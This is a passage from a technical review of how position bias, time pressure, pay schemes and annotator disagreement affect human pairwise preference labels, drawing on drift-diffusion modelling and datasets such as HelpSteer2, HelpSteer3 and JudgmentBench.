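The consistency figure is weaker evidence against a position effect than it seems. It covers all pairs, including many that matched a strong model with one that performed poorly in these languages. If only one pair in ten were a near-tie, order could decide every near-tie and 90% of verdicts would still stay the same when the order was swapped. Annotators could also call a tie, which let them give a close pair the same verdict twice without picking a winner. Watts and colleagues used the majority vote of three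 annotators as the verdict on each pair. If they calculated consistency from these majority votes, 90% could mean that individuals repeated only about 76% of their choices, assuming two options and equally difficult pairs.

The absence of an overall preference for either response is better evidence against a position effect, because a general effect would produce such a preference even if most verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. But Watts and colleagues did not report close pairs separately, so they could have missed a small effect confined to near-ties.

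### Does order dominate near-ties?

The claim that order dominates near-ties could mean that order outweighs the utility difference, or that it outweighs everything else, including noise. If β is above zero, order always outweighs a small enough utility difference. Whether it outweighs noise depends on how often people choose the favoured position when the options are equal or nearly equal.

| Comparison | Share choosing the favoured position |
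|---|---|
| Shelf goods in two identical rows | 54% |
| Equal intervals marked by flashes (implied by the fitted bias) | 54% |
| Language-model answers, slight preferences | 56% |
| Equal intervals of noise (implied by the fitted bias) | 58% |
| Identical stockings, rightmost or leftmost pair only | 77% |

Better second answers may have contributed to the 56%, so it may not measure the effect of position alone. Apart from the stockings, position predicts a single choice only slightly better than a coin flip. For people to choose the option in the favoured position in 90% of exact ties, β would have to be 2.2s. Even at Δ = 2s, they would then choose the better option only 45% of the time when it was in the unfavoured position. An effect that strong would be obvious in ordinary data.

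Order can still determine the average choice on a near-tie, because averaging removes the noise but not the position effect β. Some individuals also rely on position much more than the group does. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) gave each annotator a separate position constant in a model of pairwise judgments. They applied the model to 14,011 judgments by 94 volunteers about which of two people looked older. The method flagged 17 volunteers, with a threshold set so that about one in ten of those flagged would be a false alarm. Three had clicked the same side every time. Others had only leaned towards one side, including one who clicked right 270 times and left 90.

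Correcting for these biases mostly changed the ranking of photographs that were close together, and brought it closer to the true order of ages. In another dataset, about image quality, the bias arose because the interface selected the left button by default and some annotators accepted it.

### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position. The best version shows every pair in both orders, either to the same people at different times or to different people. At an exact tie with β = 0.2, people choose a given option 55% of the time in one order and 45% in the other, which averages to 50%. At Δ = 0.1, the average for the better option is 52%.

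Randomising the order of each pair requires fewer comparisons than showing every pair in both orders. It prevents position from favouring any model or type of answer across the dataset, but a pair that appears only once still has a label biased in one direction. Randomisation works well when each option appears in many comparisons. White and Peek's random placement turned position bias mostly into extra noise, with little effect on their final similarity measures.

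Averaging over the two orders does not fully recover the choice curve without position bias. With a utility difference of Δ = 2 and a position bias of β = 0.2, the average is 0.879 instead of 0.881. With β = 2, the average falls to 0.74, so ignoring position would substantially underestimate the preference. Including β in the model avoids this, and giving each annotator their own β allows for people who lean in opposite directions. If half of them favour the left and half the right, the group will look unbiased even though position influences everyone's labels.

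Researchers need many close comparisons to detect a small position effect. With β = 0.2, they need nearly 800 independent choices between equal options for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant departure from 50%.

Swapping the responses after people have judged them does not remove order effects from their judgments. When Wang and colleagues trained one type of model to explain its preferences, they added copies of the data with the two responses and their label reversed. This discourages the model from favouring the second position. But if an annotator chose the worse answer because it came second, both the original and the copy still label that answer as better.

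## Time pressure, pay and the speed–accuracy tradeoff

Hurrying moves choices closer to chance, whereas position biases them towards one side. In the drift-diffusion model, a person who hurries lowers the boundary b, so they need less evidence to choose. They answer sooner but make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff.

Someone who is tired, distracted or unskilled also makes more mistakes, but in the model the cause is a lower drift rate. Accuracy depends on the product of the drift rate and the boundary, so halving either reduces accuracy by the same amount, but a lower drift rate makes choices slower. An annotator whose reliability drops is therefore probably hurrying if they also get faster, and has probably lost concentration if they get slower.

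### Halving the boundary

The table compares a careful person (b = 1) with a hurried one (b = 0.5), keeping k = σ = 1.

| Utility difference Δ | Accuracy, careful | Accuracy, hurried | Fall in points | Mean time, careful | Mean time, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 11 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 15 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
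| 4 | 99.97% | 98% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Haste reduces accuracy most at moderate utility differences. At an exact tie neither option is better, so accuracy cannot fall, and on a very easy pair a little evidence is enough. The largest fall comes at Δ ≈ 1.06, where the careful person is right 89% of the time. Repeat agreement falls most at about Δ = 1.4, from 89% to 68%. Multiplying each fall in accuracy by Δ, the utility lost in a mistake, gives the average utility lost to haste, which is 0.05 at Δ = 0.5, 0.15 at Δ = 1, 0.20 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 4.

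Halving the boundary saves three-quarters of the decision time on a tie but only about half at Δ = 4, so decision time varies less with the utility difference. The careful person takes four times as long on a tie as at Δ = 4, while the hurried person takes only twice as long. Including non-decision time, which this calculation leaves out, would shrink both ratios. In an extreme case, a 460-millisecond deadline removed the effect of line difference on the response times of Link and Tindall's students. Response times are therefore a poorer guide to preference strength when people are hurried.

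A strict deadline also leads to less accurate choices than a lower boundary with the same average response time. At Δ = 1, the hurried person takes 0.23 units of time on average and is right 73% of the time. Someone who always stops after 0.23 units and picks whichever option is ahead is right only 68% of the time, because they stop at the same moment whether the evidence is clear or not.

### What people change when they hurry

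In perception experiments, an instruction is enough to produce the tradeoff. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, thirteen people judged moving stimuli. When they were told to be fast instead of accurate, their accuracy fell from 98% to 90% and their average response time fell from 593 to 498 milliseconds.

Instructions can change the boundary by as much as the worked example assumes. In a recognition memory test, *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* estimated an average boundary of 0.17 for people told to be accurate and 0.08 for people told to be fast. However, the estimated drift rate was higher in the fast group (0.08 against 0.05), so the product of the two averages was only about a quarter lower. The fast group's accuracy should therefore have fallen much less than if only the boundary had halved.

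Other studies disagree about whether the drift rate changes. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making* found that instructions changed children's boundaries and non-decision times, with strong evidence that the drift rate stayed the same. But *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a study of perceptual training, concluded that a boundary change could not explain the whole effect. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* cites several more papers in which drift rates also changed. These results make it hard to defend the common use of "speed–accuracy tradeoff" to mean only a boundary change as a description of what people do.

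The tradeoff also appears in choices that depend on personal preference. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had eight students choose between snack foods by looking at one of them. Each student made 750 choices when told to wait until they were sure and 750 when told to be as quick as possible. Under time pressure, average response time fell from 574 to 426 milliseconds, and the share of choices that matched the student's own ratings fell from 83.2% to 75.7%. In the fitted model, both the boundary and the variability of the drift rate changed. One student's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 80.1%, but two students were more accurate when they hurried, one of them by 14 percentage points. Because the study tested only eight people and gave the two instructions in separate sessions, practice or a bad day could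 explain such reversals.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, charged participants for time instead of giving them an instruction. The 112 students made 180 choices between lotteries, with a few euros in a "time account" for each choice. Each second of thought cost nothing, 10 cents, 30 cents or a euro, depending on the session.

| Cost per second | Average time | Fitted boundary | Fitted drift rate |
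|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 s | 2.73 | 0.35 |
| 10 cents | 1.77 s | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| 30 cents | 1.70 s | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| 1 euro | 1.30 s | 1.34 | 0.40 |

The highest price halved the boundary and did not lower the drift rate. For a pair with an average utility difference, the estimated chance of choosing the worse lottery rose from 24% to 35%. Most of the speedup came with the first 10 cents, so a small incentive may be enough to make people rush.

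This design also shows why a simple correlation between time and accuracy is misleading. Across all choices, each extra second was associated with a 1.4 percentage point lower chance of choosing the better lottery, because people took longer on harder pairs. When Hausfeld and Resnjanskij used only the differences in time caused by the prices, an extra second raised that chance by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. The main weakness is that each price applied to a single session of 28 students, so any other difference between sessions would look like an effect of the price.

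Some effects of time pressure are not a matter of noise at all. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, 45 people chose between a sure amount and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as gains or as losses. With unlimited time, they took the gamble 52% of the time when the outcomes were gains. With one second, they took it 34% of the time. Lowering an unbiased boundary should move choices towards 50%, and these moved away from it. The study's explanation is that people looked at different information when they had less time. (When the outcomes were losses, they took the gamble 64% of the time with or without the limit.)

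*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found that 99 online workers doing a reward-search task paid less attention to value and repeated their past choices more often when under time pressure. If annotators do the same, repeat agreement could stay steady or rise while the quality of their judgments falls.

### Mixing easy and hard choices

Someone facing a mix of easy and hard pairs can't set a suitable boundary for each pair in advance, because they don't yet know how hard it is. *Decision Speed Induces Context Effects in Choice* reports two experiments in which some decisions took longer than others although they were equally difficult. People based the slower decisions on less evidence when these were mixed with faster ones than when they came in a separate block. A near-tie might similarly get less thought among easy pairs than among other near-ties, although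 the experiments varied timing and not how close the options were in utility.

*Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* (Bhui, 2019) deliberately mixed close and distant pairs. In the moving-dot experiment described earlier, 23 students each made 200 choices, and Bhui told them how the numbers of dots varied. The two directions typically differed by about eight dots, worth between one and a half and just over three cents, and students spent around four seconds on each choice. The falling boundary fitted better than a constant one because only the falling one matched how rare very slow responses were, which suggests that people do abandon choices that take too long.

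In *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014) found that people consistently spent too long on choices where they were close to indifferent, and that a simple intervention left them better off. In further experiments published in 2016, people did not respond to incentives to spend their time on the choices that mattered most, but they allocated their time better when they were cut off for taking too long.

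In the drift-diffusion model, such a blunt rule can work because it mainly interrupts near-ties, and nobody has to know in advance which pairs those are. Suppose an experimenter interrupts every choice that has lasted one unit of time, and the person then picks whichever option is ahead. With the careful person's values, the rule interrupts 37% of exact ties, 25% of choices at Δ = 1 and 7% at Δ = 2. It saves 30% of the average time on ties, where nothing is lost because the options are equally good. Accuracy falls by about five percentage points at Δ = 1 and by one point at Δ = 2. Halving the boundary instead lowers accuracy by 15 and 10 points but saves much more time, so neither rule is better for every purpose.

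Hausfeld and Resnjanskij dispute that it is irrational to spend longer on close choices, because a smaller utility difference makes a choice harder as well as less important. They are right that the correlation between small utility differences and slow choices doesn't by itself show irrationality, but the cut-off experiments don't rely on that correlation. Bhui's results are also compatible with people wasting time, since a decision boundary can fall at a sensible rate and still start too high.

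### What a piece rate rewards

Many annotators earn a fixed amount per label. Suppose that amount is w, that reading and clicking take t₀, and that the mean decision time with boundary b is D(b). Income per unit of time is then

w / (t₀ + D(b)).

Raising the boundary increases D(b) without changing pay, so income is highest when the boundary is zero and the annotator chooses at random. If t₀ = 1 and every pair has Δ = 1, an annotator who lowers b from 1 to 0 earns 76% more, and would earn even more by not reading the answers.

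Now suppose that a correct label also earns a bonus B, and let P(b) be the probability of a correct label. Income per unit of time becomes

(w + B · P(b)) / (t₀ + D(b)).

For small b, accuracy rises in proportion to b, while decision time rises only in proportion to b². Any bonus, however small, therefore makes some thought worthwhile unless the options are exactly tied. The amount of thought that is worthwhile depends on the difference in pay between right and wrong labels. The table keeps t₀ = 1 and Δ = 1.

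| Pay for a correct label | Pay for a wrong label | Best boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1w | w | 0.02 | 51% |
| 2w | w | 0.16 | 58% |
| w | 0 | 0.40 | 69% |
| w | −w | 0.88 | 85% |

When people are paid only for correct labels, accuracy is still 69%, because a guess earns half the full rate on average and takes no thinking time. Guessing earns nothing on average only when the penalty for a mistake equals the pay for a correct label.

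Audits can create the same incentives as paying only for correct labels. If a company checks a fraction q of labels and deducts F for each mistake it finds, a mistake costs the annotator qF on average. If it checks one label in 20 and deducts the pay for 20 labels per mistake found, the average deduction per mistake equals the pay for one label, so the two schemes are equivalent, at least for an annotator who doesn't mind the risk. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but does not reward care, so the outcome depends on the annotator's other motives. Adding an hourly quota restores the time pressure.

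Preference labels are harder to audit because there is no answer key, so an annotator's choices are usually checked against another person's. If that person picks the better option with probability r, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the annotator's chance of matching them by only 2r − 1 points. The gain is 0.76 points when r is 0.88, 0.2 points when r is 0.6, and zero on an exact tie. Bonuses for agreement therefore reward careful work mostly on the clearer pairs.

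### Evidence from crowd work

Taken literally, the piece-rate calculation wrongly predicts how people behave. In experiments reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, received a flat 50 cents and transcribed 95.2% of handwritten words correctly, which nobody could do by guessing.

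Part of the reason is that even when pay is flat, a requester on the site can reject poor work, which costs the worker the payment and lowers their approval rating. To test whether this matters, Ho and colleagues had 1,000 workers look for 20 spelling mistakes in an article, and guaranteed some of them payment as long as they found at least one. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. The guaranteed workers still did far more than they had to, so fear of rejection doesn't fully explain workers' effort. Pride, habit or enjoyment could also contribute.

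A $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found raised the average number found by 1.3. An unconditional extra $1 had the same effect but cost more ($1.50 per worker rather than $0.97). In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus made little or no difference. This result is consistent with the claim that any bonus encourages some thought, because the predicted gain in the table from a bonus worth a tenth of the base pay is about one percentage point, which an experiment of this size would miss.

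The result for unconditional pay conflicts with earlier work. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that workers who earned more per task completed more tasks but did not do them better. Higher pay also made them think their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier studies already knew what standard they had to meet, or found the tasks easy. The income formula may also explain the conflict, because doubling every payment leaves the best boundary unchanged if workers can spend the time they save on more tasks at the same rate. But Ho and colleagues let each worker do the task only once, so hurrying could not earn a worker another payment from them.

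Mason and Watts also found that workers did better work for less money when they were paid for completing a quota than when they were paid an equivalent piece rate.

In the experiment closest to pairwise comparison, Ho and colleagues asked workers whether two images were identical or slightly different, assigning 200 workers to each pay scheme. Workers who could earn a $1 bonus for judging 80% of the 20 pairs correctly outperformed every other group, including those who received the extra dollar regardless of their accuracy.

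Bonuses had no clear effect on how well workers transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. There was little room to improve on the handwriting, but workers on flat pay got only 75.4% of the spoken words right, and bonuses at three different thresholds did not raise that. Ho and colleagues noticed that workers who spent longer did better at finding spelling mistakes and comparing images, but not at either kind of transcription. They conclude that bonuses help only where extra effort improves the work, and recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether it does.

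A pilot study of preference labels should compare workers who judged the same pairs. Answers on near-ties can be both slow and wrong, which could hide the benefit of taking care if workers judged different pairs.

The size of a bonus may matter less than its presence. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that changing the size of performance pay alone affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base payment and no group worked without one.

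Pay can affect more than the boundary. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* found that rewarded people became both faster and more accurate. A boundary change can't improve both, but closer attention can, by raising the drift rate. In Bhui's dot experiment, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 68.2% and average time fell by more than half a second when the pay doubled, but the higher pay always came second, so practice may explain the improvement.

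Attention may also explain why time limits sometimes improve crowd work. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search query and compared their answers with those of expert assessors. Quality improved when workers had a time limit, and was best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. If a limit only forced people to decide on less evidence, quality should have fallen. The limit may have kept workers from getting distracted, or discouraged those doing several tasks at once. The best limit for judging one document is a poor guide to how long someone needs to compare two long answers.

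A suggestion about how long a task should take can act as a deadline. In a laboratory experiment, Bhui gave workers information about completion times. Once they passed the time they expected to need, they sped up, did worse work and lost earnings. An annotation company that displays an average time per label could have the same effect on annotators who are reading carefully.

None of these experiments varied pay or time limits while people compared language-model answers, so applying their results to preference labelling is an inference. Checking a factual claim in an answer resembles looking for spelling mistakes, and a bonus might well help. Effort is less likely to improve a choice between two equally accurate answers with slightly different tones. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to pay schemes and have them judge the same pairs twice. If flat piece rates lower the boundary,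 agreement between the two judgements should fall most on moderately clear pairs, and response times should fall most on near-ties.

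## Agreement between annotators of language-model responses

Few annotators see the same pair of answers twice, so developers usually check preference labels by measuring whether different people agree. In 2023, researchers published people's comparisons of chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions, and Meta asked annotators working on its Llama 2 models to rate how much better the chosen answer was. Later datasets include several such ratings for each pair. These ratings can be used to test whether people agree more when one answer is clearly better, but the results depend heavily on which labels researchers keep and how they count them.

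### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. Two people flipping coins would reach 50%, and two people who both usually favour the same model would reach more, even if they never looked closely at a particular pair. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

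Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each chose each answer at the same overall rate but independently of the other. Kappa is 0 at that level and 1 when they always agree. If both choose each answer half the time, expected agreement is 50%, and raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. If both choose one model's answers 80% of the time, expected agreement is 68%, and raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators.

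Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), where language models acted as the judges, raw agreement averaged 78% but kappa only 0.39, which implies expected agreement of roughly 64%. A low kappa isn't always a sign of poor judgment, though. If one model really is better on nearly every pair, annotators who recognise this will have high expected agreement, so their kappa can be low even when their judgments are correct.

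Ties complicate both measures. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of trained staff and outside annotators on 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs, or 77% when ties were left out, but they chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. In most of their disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

For strength ratings, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Suppose annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The quadratic version is

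weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Quadratically weighted kappa counts a disagreement between −1 and +1 as 4 and one between −3 and +3 as 36, so it is a poor measure of agreement on near-ties. For example, if two annotators always agree on half the pairs, rating them −3 or +3 equally often, and each choose at random between −1 and +1 on the other half, they favour the same answer on 75% of pairs. Their ordinary kappa for direction is 0.5, but their weighted kappa is 0.9.

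### Noise or different preferences

Suppose that one annotator chooses answer A with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. They agree with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Two annotators who choose independently agree 58% of the time if both choose response A 70% of the time, or if one chooses it 90% of the time and the other 60%.

The same ambiguity remains when they label many pairs. In every row of the table below, two annotators agree on 68% of pairs.

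| Source of disagreement | How often each picks their own favourite | Pairs on which their favourites differ | Agreement with each other | Agreement with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 80% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| Different preferences only | 100% | 32% | 68% | 100% |
| Both | 90% | 22% | 68% | 82% |

If each person labels each pair once, the data look the same in all three cases. With the answers in random order, both annotators choose A on 34% of pairs, both choose B on 34%, and they disagree on the remaining 32%. A second round of labels from the same people would distinguish the cases, because annotators agree with themselves more often than with each other only if their choice probabilities differ.

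Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove real disagreement between annotators. In a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer as before only 68% of the time. This suggests that noise would keep agreement between people well below 100% even if they all had the same preferences.

### How filtering raises agreement

In HelpSteer2-Preference, most pairs of responses had three to five annotators, who rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and then rated how much better one was than the other. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. The helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points in 93.4% of strong preferences and by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators preferred one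 overall in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

The correlation suggests that strength ratings carry some information about the size of the utility difference, but it doesn't measure agreement between people. The same annotators gave both kinds of rating in the same task, and Wang and colleagues averaged each kind over several people after discarding outliers.

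Agreement on the original preference ratings was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. If ratings followed a bell curve, two annotators with this level of agreement would favour the same response about 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs whose three ratings still spanned more than two points. This raised weighted kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rating rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

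This kind of filtering produces a high kappa even when the ratings contain no information. If three annotators ignored the answers and picked at random from the six ratings (the scale had no zero), their weighted kappa would be zero. Of the 216 possible combinations of three ratings, 60 span two points or less, and among those the weighted kappa is 0.83. Removing the combinations that average close to zero raises it to 0.86. Both figures are almost as high as those for the real data.

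The two-point limit would, however, remove 72% of pairs if three annotators rated at random, compared with 10% of the real pairs. This is only mildly reassuring, because the limit gets looser as the number of annotators rises. With five annotators it never removes a pair, because at least three must favour the same response, and three ratings on the same side of zero can't span more than two points. The original figure of 0.489 is therefore a much better measure of how much the annotators agreed.

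Removing uncertain labels may make sense for training a model, but it discards many of the pairs that matter most for studying near-ties.

### The HelpSteer3 audit

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same filter on a larger dataset, with over 40,000 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether strong ratings from some annotators predict what another annotator will choose. They set aside one person's rating at a time and kept the case only if all the others favoured the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and 100% of the time at every higher strength.

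The 100% figures follow from the filter, which keeps only pairs whose three ratings are within two points of each other. If one annotator disagrees with the other two about which response is better, all three must have said "slightly better", because even ratings of +2 and −1 are three points apart. So whenever the other two annotators' average strength is above 1, the third must agree with them.

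The audit's totals fit this explanation. The audit covered 7,165 held-out ratings from 2,467 pairs. Each unanimous pair contributes three cases, while a two-to-one split contributes one, because the other two annotators agree only when the dissenter is held out. The totals therefore imply 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 splits. The 96.35% figure also corresponds to 118 disagreements, all in the group with the weakest ratings.

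If three annotators had rated every pair at random, the same filter and test would have given 90% agreement at low strength and 100% at higher strengths. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their 100% figures apply only where the other annotators were unanimous and don't mean that everyone agreed. The filter is a more serious problem because it would produce those figures whatever the annotators thought.

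The unfiltered kappa from HelpSteer2 allows a rough estimate of the real relation. Suppose that individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. When one annotator says "slightly better", a second would favour the same response about 61% of the time, compared with about 71% for "better" and 80% for "much better". Agreement still rises with strength, but it starts much lower and stays well below 100%.

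Strength ratings also depend on who collects them. In HelpSteer3, most ratings of general, scientific and coding answers clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those of non-English answers clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues note that a different company supplied the non-English annotators, and suggest that the company behind the other ratings may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts. The non-English prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. A rating of "slightly better" may therefore correspond to different utility differences in different parts of the same dataset.

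### Documents written to be better or worse

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues set the quality gap by telling a model how good each legal document should be, so the gap does not depend on annotators' own ratings. In the subset of comparisons described earlier, lawyers preferred excellent documents to good ones 64.2% of the time and to intermediate ones 74.4% of the time. On the logistic choice curve, these rates correspond to utility differences of 0.58s and 1.07s, where s is the noise scale, so two steps in quality had nearly twice the effect of one.

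The effect on agreement is smaller. If all lawyers had the same choice probabilities, two of them would agree 54% of the time when choosing between an excellent and a good document, and 62% of the time when choosing between an excellent and an intermediate one.

Pooling many choices makes the same judgments look far more reliable. Yang and colleagues combined the choices on each task, about 17 for each pair of levels. Excellent documents then ranked above intermediate ones in 29 of 30 tasks, and adjacent levels were in the intended order 88% of the time. If each choice is right 64% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 89% of the time, so individual lawyers could have been only that accurate. Pooling also explains why a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, while any two lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time.

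Quality has much less effect on lawyers' choices after allowing for length. The document intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons, and lawyers mostly stopped preferring the excellent documents when the weaker ones were longer. Yang and colleagues estimate what would happen with no length advantage on either side, by assuming that a longer document gains as much from its length as a shorter one loses. Lawyers would then choose excellent documents over good ones 54.6% of the time and over intermediate ones 58.6%. At those rates, two lawyers would agree 50% of the time in the first comparison and 51% in the second.

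This may be an overcorrection, because a longer legal analysis can be better by covering more, and the rewritten documents may have gained substance as well as length. The estimate is also imprecise. Across both comparisons, the 95% interval for the share choosing the excellent document is about 51% to 63%. Even at 63%, two lawyers would agree only 53% of the time.

The amount of extra length seemed to matter little. Lawyers chose the intended document 64.0% of the time when the difference in word count was in the smallest quarter and 65.7% when it was in the largest. They may have favoured the longer document without much regard to how much longer it was.

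The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while scoring one document with a checklist took 4.73 minutes. Lawyers were somewhat more accurate when they worked slowly, choosing the intended document in 70.8% of the slower half of evaluations and 64.9% of the faster half. Konovalov and Krajbich found the opposite when they compared each person's own slow and fast choices. But the lawyers' figures mix different people and tasks, so the slower half could be more accurate because careful lawyers did more of it. Yang and colleagues do not report times by quality gap, so it is unclear whether lawyers spent longer when the documents were closer in quality.

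Lawyers' experience made a larger difference. Those with four to seven years in practice chose the intended document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. Senior lawyers may prefer shorter documents, or may have read less carefully. It isn't possible to tell which from these data, because the most senior group had only seven members and nobody judged the same comparison twice under the same conditions.

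### Research answers and arguments

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank long answers to computer-science research questions, three at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts completed each comparison, which took 45 to 50 minutes. They agreed on 55.3% of pairs of answers from the two best systems, which were the closest in quality, and on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems.

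This rise in agreement is uncertain. Agreement across all six systems was 55.0%, no higher than for the two best, so it was noticeably higher only when the systems compared were far apart in quality. If each pair of systems appeared equally often, the two figures that differ by 18 percentage points each come from about 40 comparisons, and the margin of error on that difference is about 21 points. Hwang and colleagues also used the experts' overall ranking to decide which systems were close, and systems that experts agree about tend to end up far apart in such a ranking.

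Hwang and colleagues also lowered the agreement figures by counting a disagreement whenever one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that giving these cases half credit would raise overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit could raise it to only 77.5%, even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit could produce 82.9%, and if they used that, the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

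Some of the disagreement seems to come from different standards. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

Agreement did not rise with the quality gap in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. They agreed on 58.4% of pairs with a small gap, 51.5% with a medium gap and 58.3% with a large one. A language model's earlier comparisons determined the size of the gap, and the model's choices correlated at only 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. Some pairs with a large gap by the model's comparisons were therefore probably close for the people reading them.

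### Stories by frontier models

Agreement was barely above chance in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories and had to pick one story from each pair. The stories in a pair were written either by GPT-5 and GPT-4o or by DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Two students preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.038. They agreed most about which story showed more empathy, at 59.2%.

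The paper attributes the low agreement partly to small differences in quality. Readers' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.60 in an earlier study that included weaker models and human writers, compared with about 0.27 for averages of five readers in the new data. But readers in the earlier study scored stories individually instead of choosing between them, and neither study measured the quality gap for each pair. The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed as evidence that they could recognise a clear difference. Random choices would produce about one such pair among the 60 on average.

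The paper argues that the students really had different tastes. One piece of evidence is that each student's overall preference tended to match their verdicts on certain qualities, such as engagement or authenticity, and that these qualities differed from student to student. This evidence is weak because the students gave all their verdicts on a pair together, so someone who picked a story on a whim may also have judged it more engaging.

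Differences in which models the students favoured are better evidence. One student chose the story from the newer, reasoning-trained model 80% of the time, and another did so 36.7% of the time. With 60 choices each, chance is unlikely to produce such a wide range. Although no pair was repeated, the students compared the same models many times, which made a stable preference for one style visible.

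These general leanings explain only part of the disagreement. In the paper's statistical models, the variance between students was typically 0.38 and the variance between pairs 0.28, on a scale where the remaining logistic noise has a variance of 3.29. So less than 20% of the variation came from students' general leanings and from differences between stories that everyone noticed. The rest could be random noise or students' individual reactions to particular stories. Asking the same students about the same pairs again would show which.

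### How steeply agreement rises with the quality gap

The table compares agreement on the closest and most distant pairs. The first row is the estimate from HelpSteer2's unfiltered kappa, and the rows for legal documents are calculated from the lawyers' choice shares.

| Comparison | How the gap was measured | Agreement, small gap | Agreement, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | One annotator's strength rating | 61% | 80% |
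| Research answers | Systems' ranking in the same judgments | 55% | 73% |
| Legal documents | Quality requested from the model | 54% | 62% |
| Legal documents, length balanced | Quality requested from the model | 50% | 51% |
| Persuasive arguments | A language model's comparisons | 58% | 58% |

Agreement rises most with the quality gap when human judgments are also used to measure that gap. This measure is partly circular, but it also comes closest to measuring what people value. The requested quality levels and the language model's scores avoid the circularity, but they may understate the rise because they capture differences that readers don't care about. A rise of 10 to 20 percentage points from close pairs to clearly different ones seems a reasonable estimate for the kinds of answers in these studies, though it may be smaller when the answers are equally long. The near-perfect agreement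 in filtered data is not a good guide to agreement on either kind of pair.

Agreement between people can also rise slowly even if each person becomes consistent quickly. Suppose that one reader in five prefers brief answers and the rest prefer detailed ones. As the difference in detail grows, each reader finds the choice easier and eventually makes the same choice every time. But two readers chosen at random will still agree only 68% of the time. When preferences differ like this, the rise in agreement between annotators understates how much a larger utility difference improves each person's consistency.

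## Comparisons of robot trajectories

Robot developers ask people to compare motions because it is hard to write down exactly how a robot should carry a plate across a kitchen, but fairly easy to watch two attempts and pick the better one. Chatbot developers ask people to compare answers for much the same reason. Engineers call each complete motion a trajectory, and they use people's choices to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores any trajectory.

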